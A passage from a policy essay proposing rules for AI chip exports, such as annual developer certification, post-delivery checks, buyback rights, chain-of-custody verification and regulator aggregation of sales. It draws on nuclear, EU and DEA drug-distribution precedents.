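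Some conditions for AI developers could work the same way. A regulator can measure how much computing power a developer has and compare it with the amount declared. But the regulator can't tell from quantities how well Alder protects its model weights, and the arms and chemical certificates offer no useful precedent for auditing its security. The EU system is slightly more useful because it examines a company's internal controls, though for exports rather than computer security.

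The choice of certifier also matters. A government that certifies its own companies knows them well but may not want to lose their business. A country that hopes to attract data centers has an incentive to approve a careless developer, even without corruption. Outside inspectors reduce this problem. The nuclear guidelines still show some favoritism because they require safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons, and an export rule that exempted American laboratories would have the same defect.

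Rival suppliers of nuclear goods, such as the United States and China, have agreed on the same basic export conditions, so a buyer that one refuses can't simply turn to the other. No such agreement covers chipmaking, so SMIC could supply a developer that TSMC had refused.

### What a chip rule could adopt

Status should expire unless the developer renews it. EU certificates last up to five years, and US drug distributors renew their registrations every year. One year seems more suitable for AI developers, because their models and security needs change quickly. Renewal also lets the regulator review a developer again without first proving a violation. But regulators fall behind, as BIS did with chip designers' applications, so a developer that applies on time should keep its status until the regulator decides.

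Buyers should agree to post-delivery checks before they receive the chips. Switzerland has importing governments sign such a commitment for risky destinations, which avoids a dispute over access after the seller has lost its leverage. Refusing a check should count as failing it. Refusal was the most common problem in Blue Lantern's unfavorable cases, and treating it as inconclusive would reward buyers for denying access.

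The sales contract could also give the supplier a right to buy the chips back if the developer loses its status, as the nuclear guidelines do for reactors and fuel. This would address one weakness of the model clause, which lets a developer that has lost its status keep using its chips. A gradual buyback would disrupt the developer's customers less than a sudden one.

Every seller in the chip supply chain should have to check the next buyer, as drug companies do. TSMC would confirm that Nvidia was registered, Nvidia would check the server maker, and so on down to the cloud provider, which would check the developer. Each company would be responsible only for its own customers, and an unregistered reseller would have fewer places to enter the chain.

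The duty to report suspicious orders needs numerical thresholds, which the drug rules lack. Whether an order is "unusual" is a particularly bad test for AI chips, because a legitimate new cloud company may double its orders every few months. A regulator could require sellers to report any customer whose orders exceeded a fixed amount of computing power or grew faster than a set rate. The seller could still deliver unless it had other reasons for doubt, so this rule would be less likely to cut off honest customers than one requiring sellers to refuse orders above a threshold.

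The regulator should receive a record of every sale and total each buyer's purchases. Suppose an unregistered developer buys 2,000 H100s from each of six distributors. Each distributor would see only its own 2,000, but the regulator would see all 12,000, which exceeds the model clause's threshold of about 10,000. The regulator should also tell distributors when a customer's combined purchases approach the threshold, as the DEA now has to do for pharmacies. The DEA had years of sales data while the opioid crisis grew, so a chip rule should set a deadline for the regulator to investigate the orders it flags.
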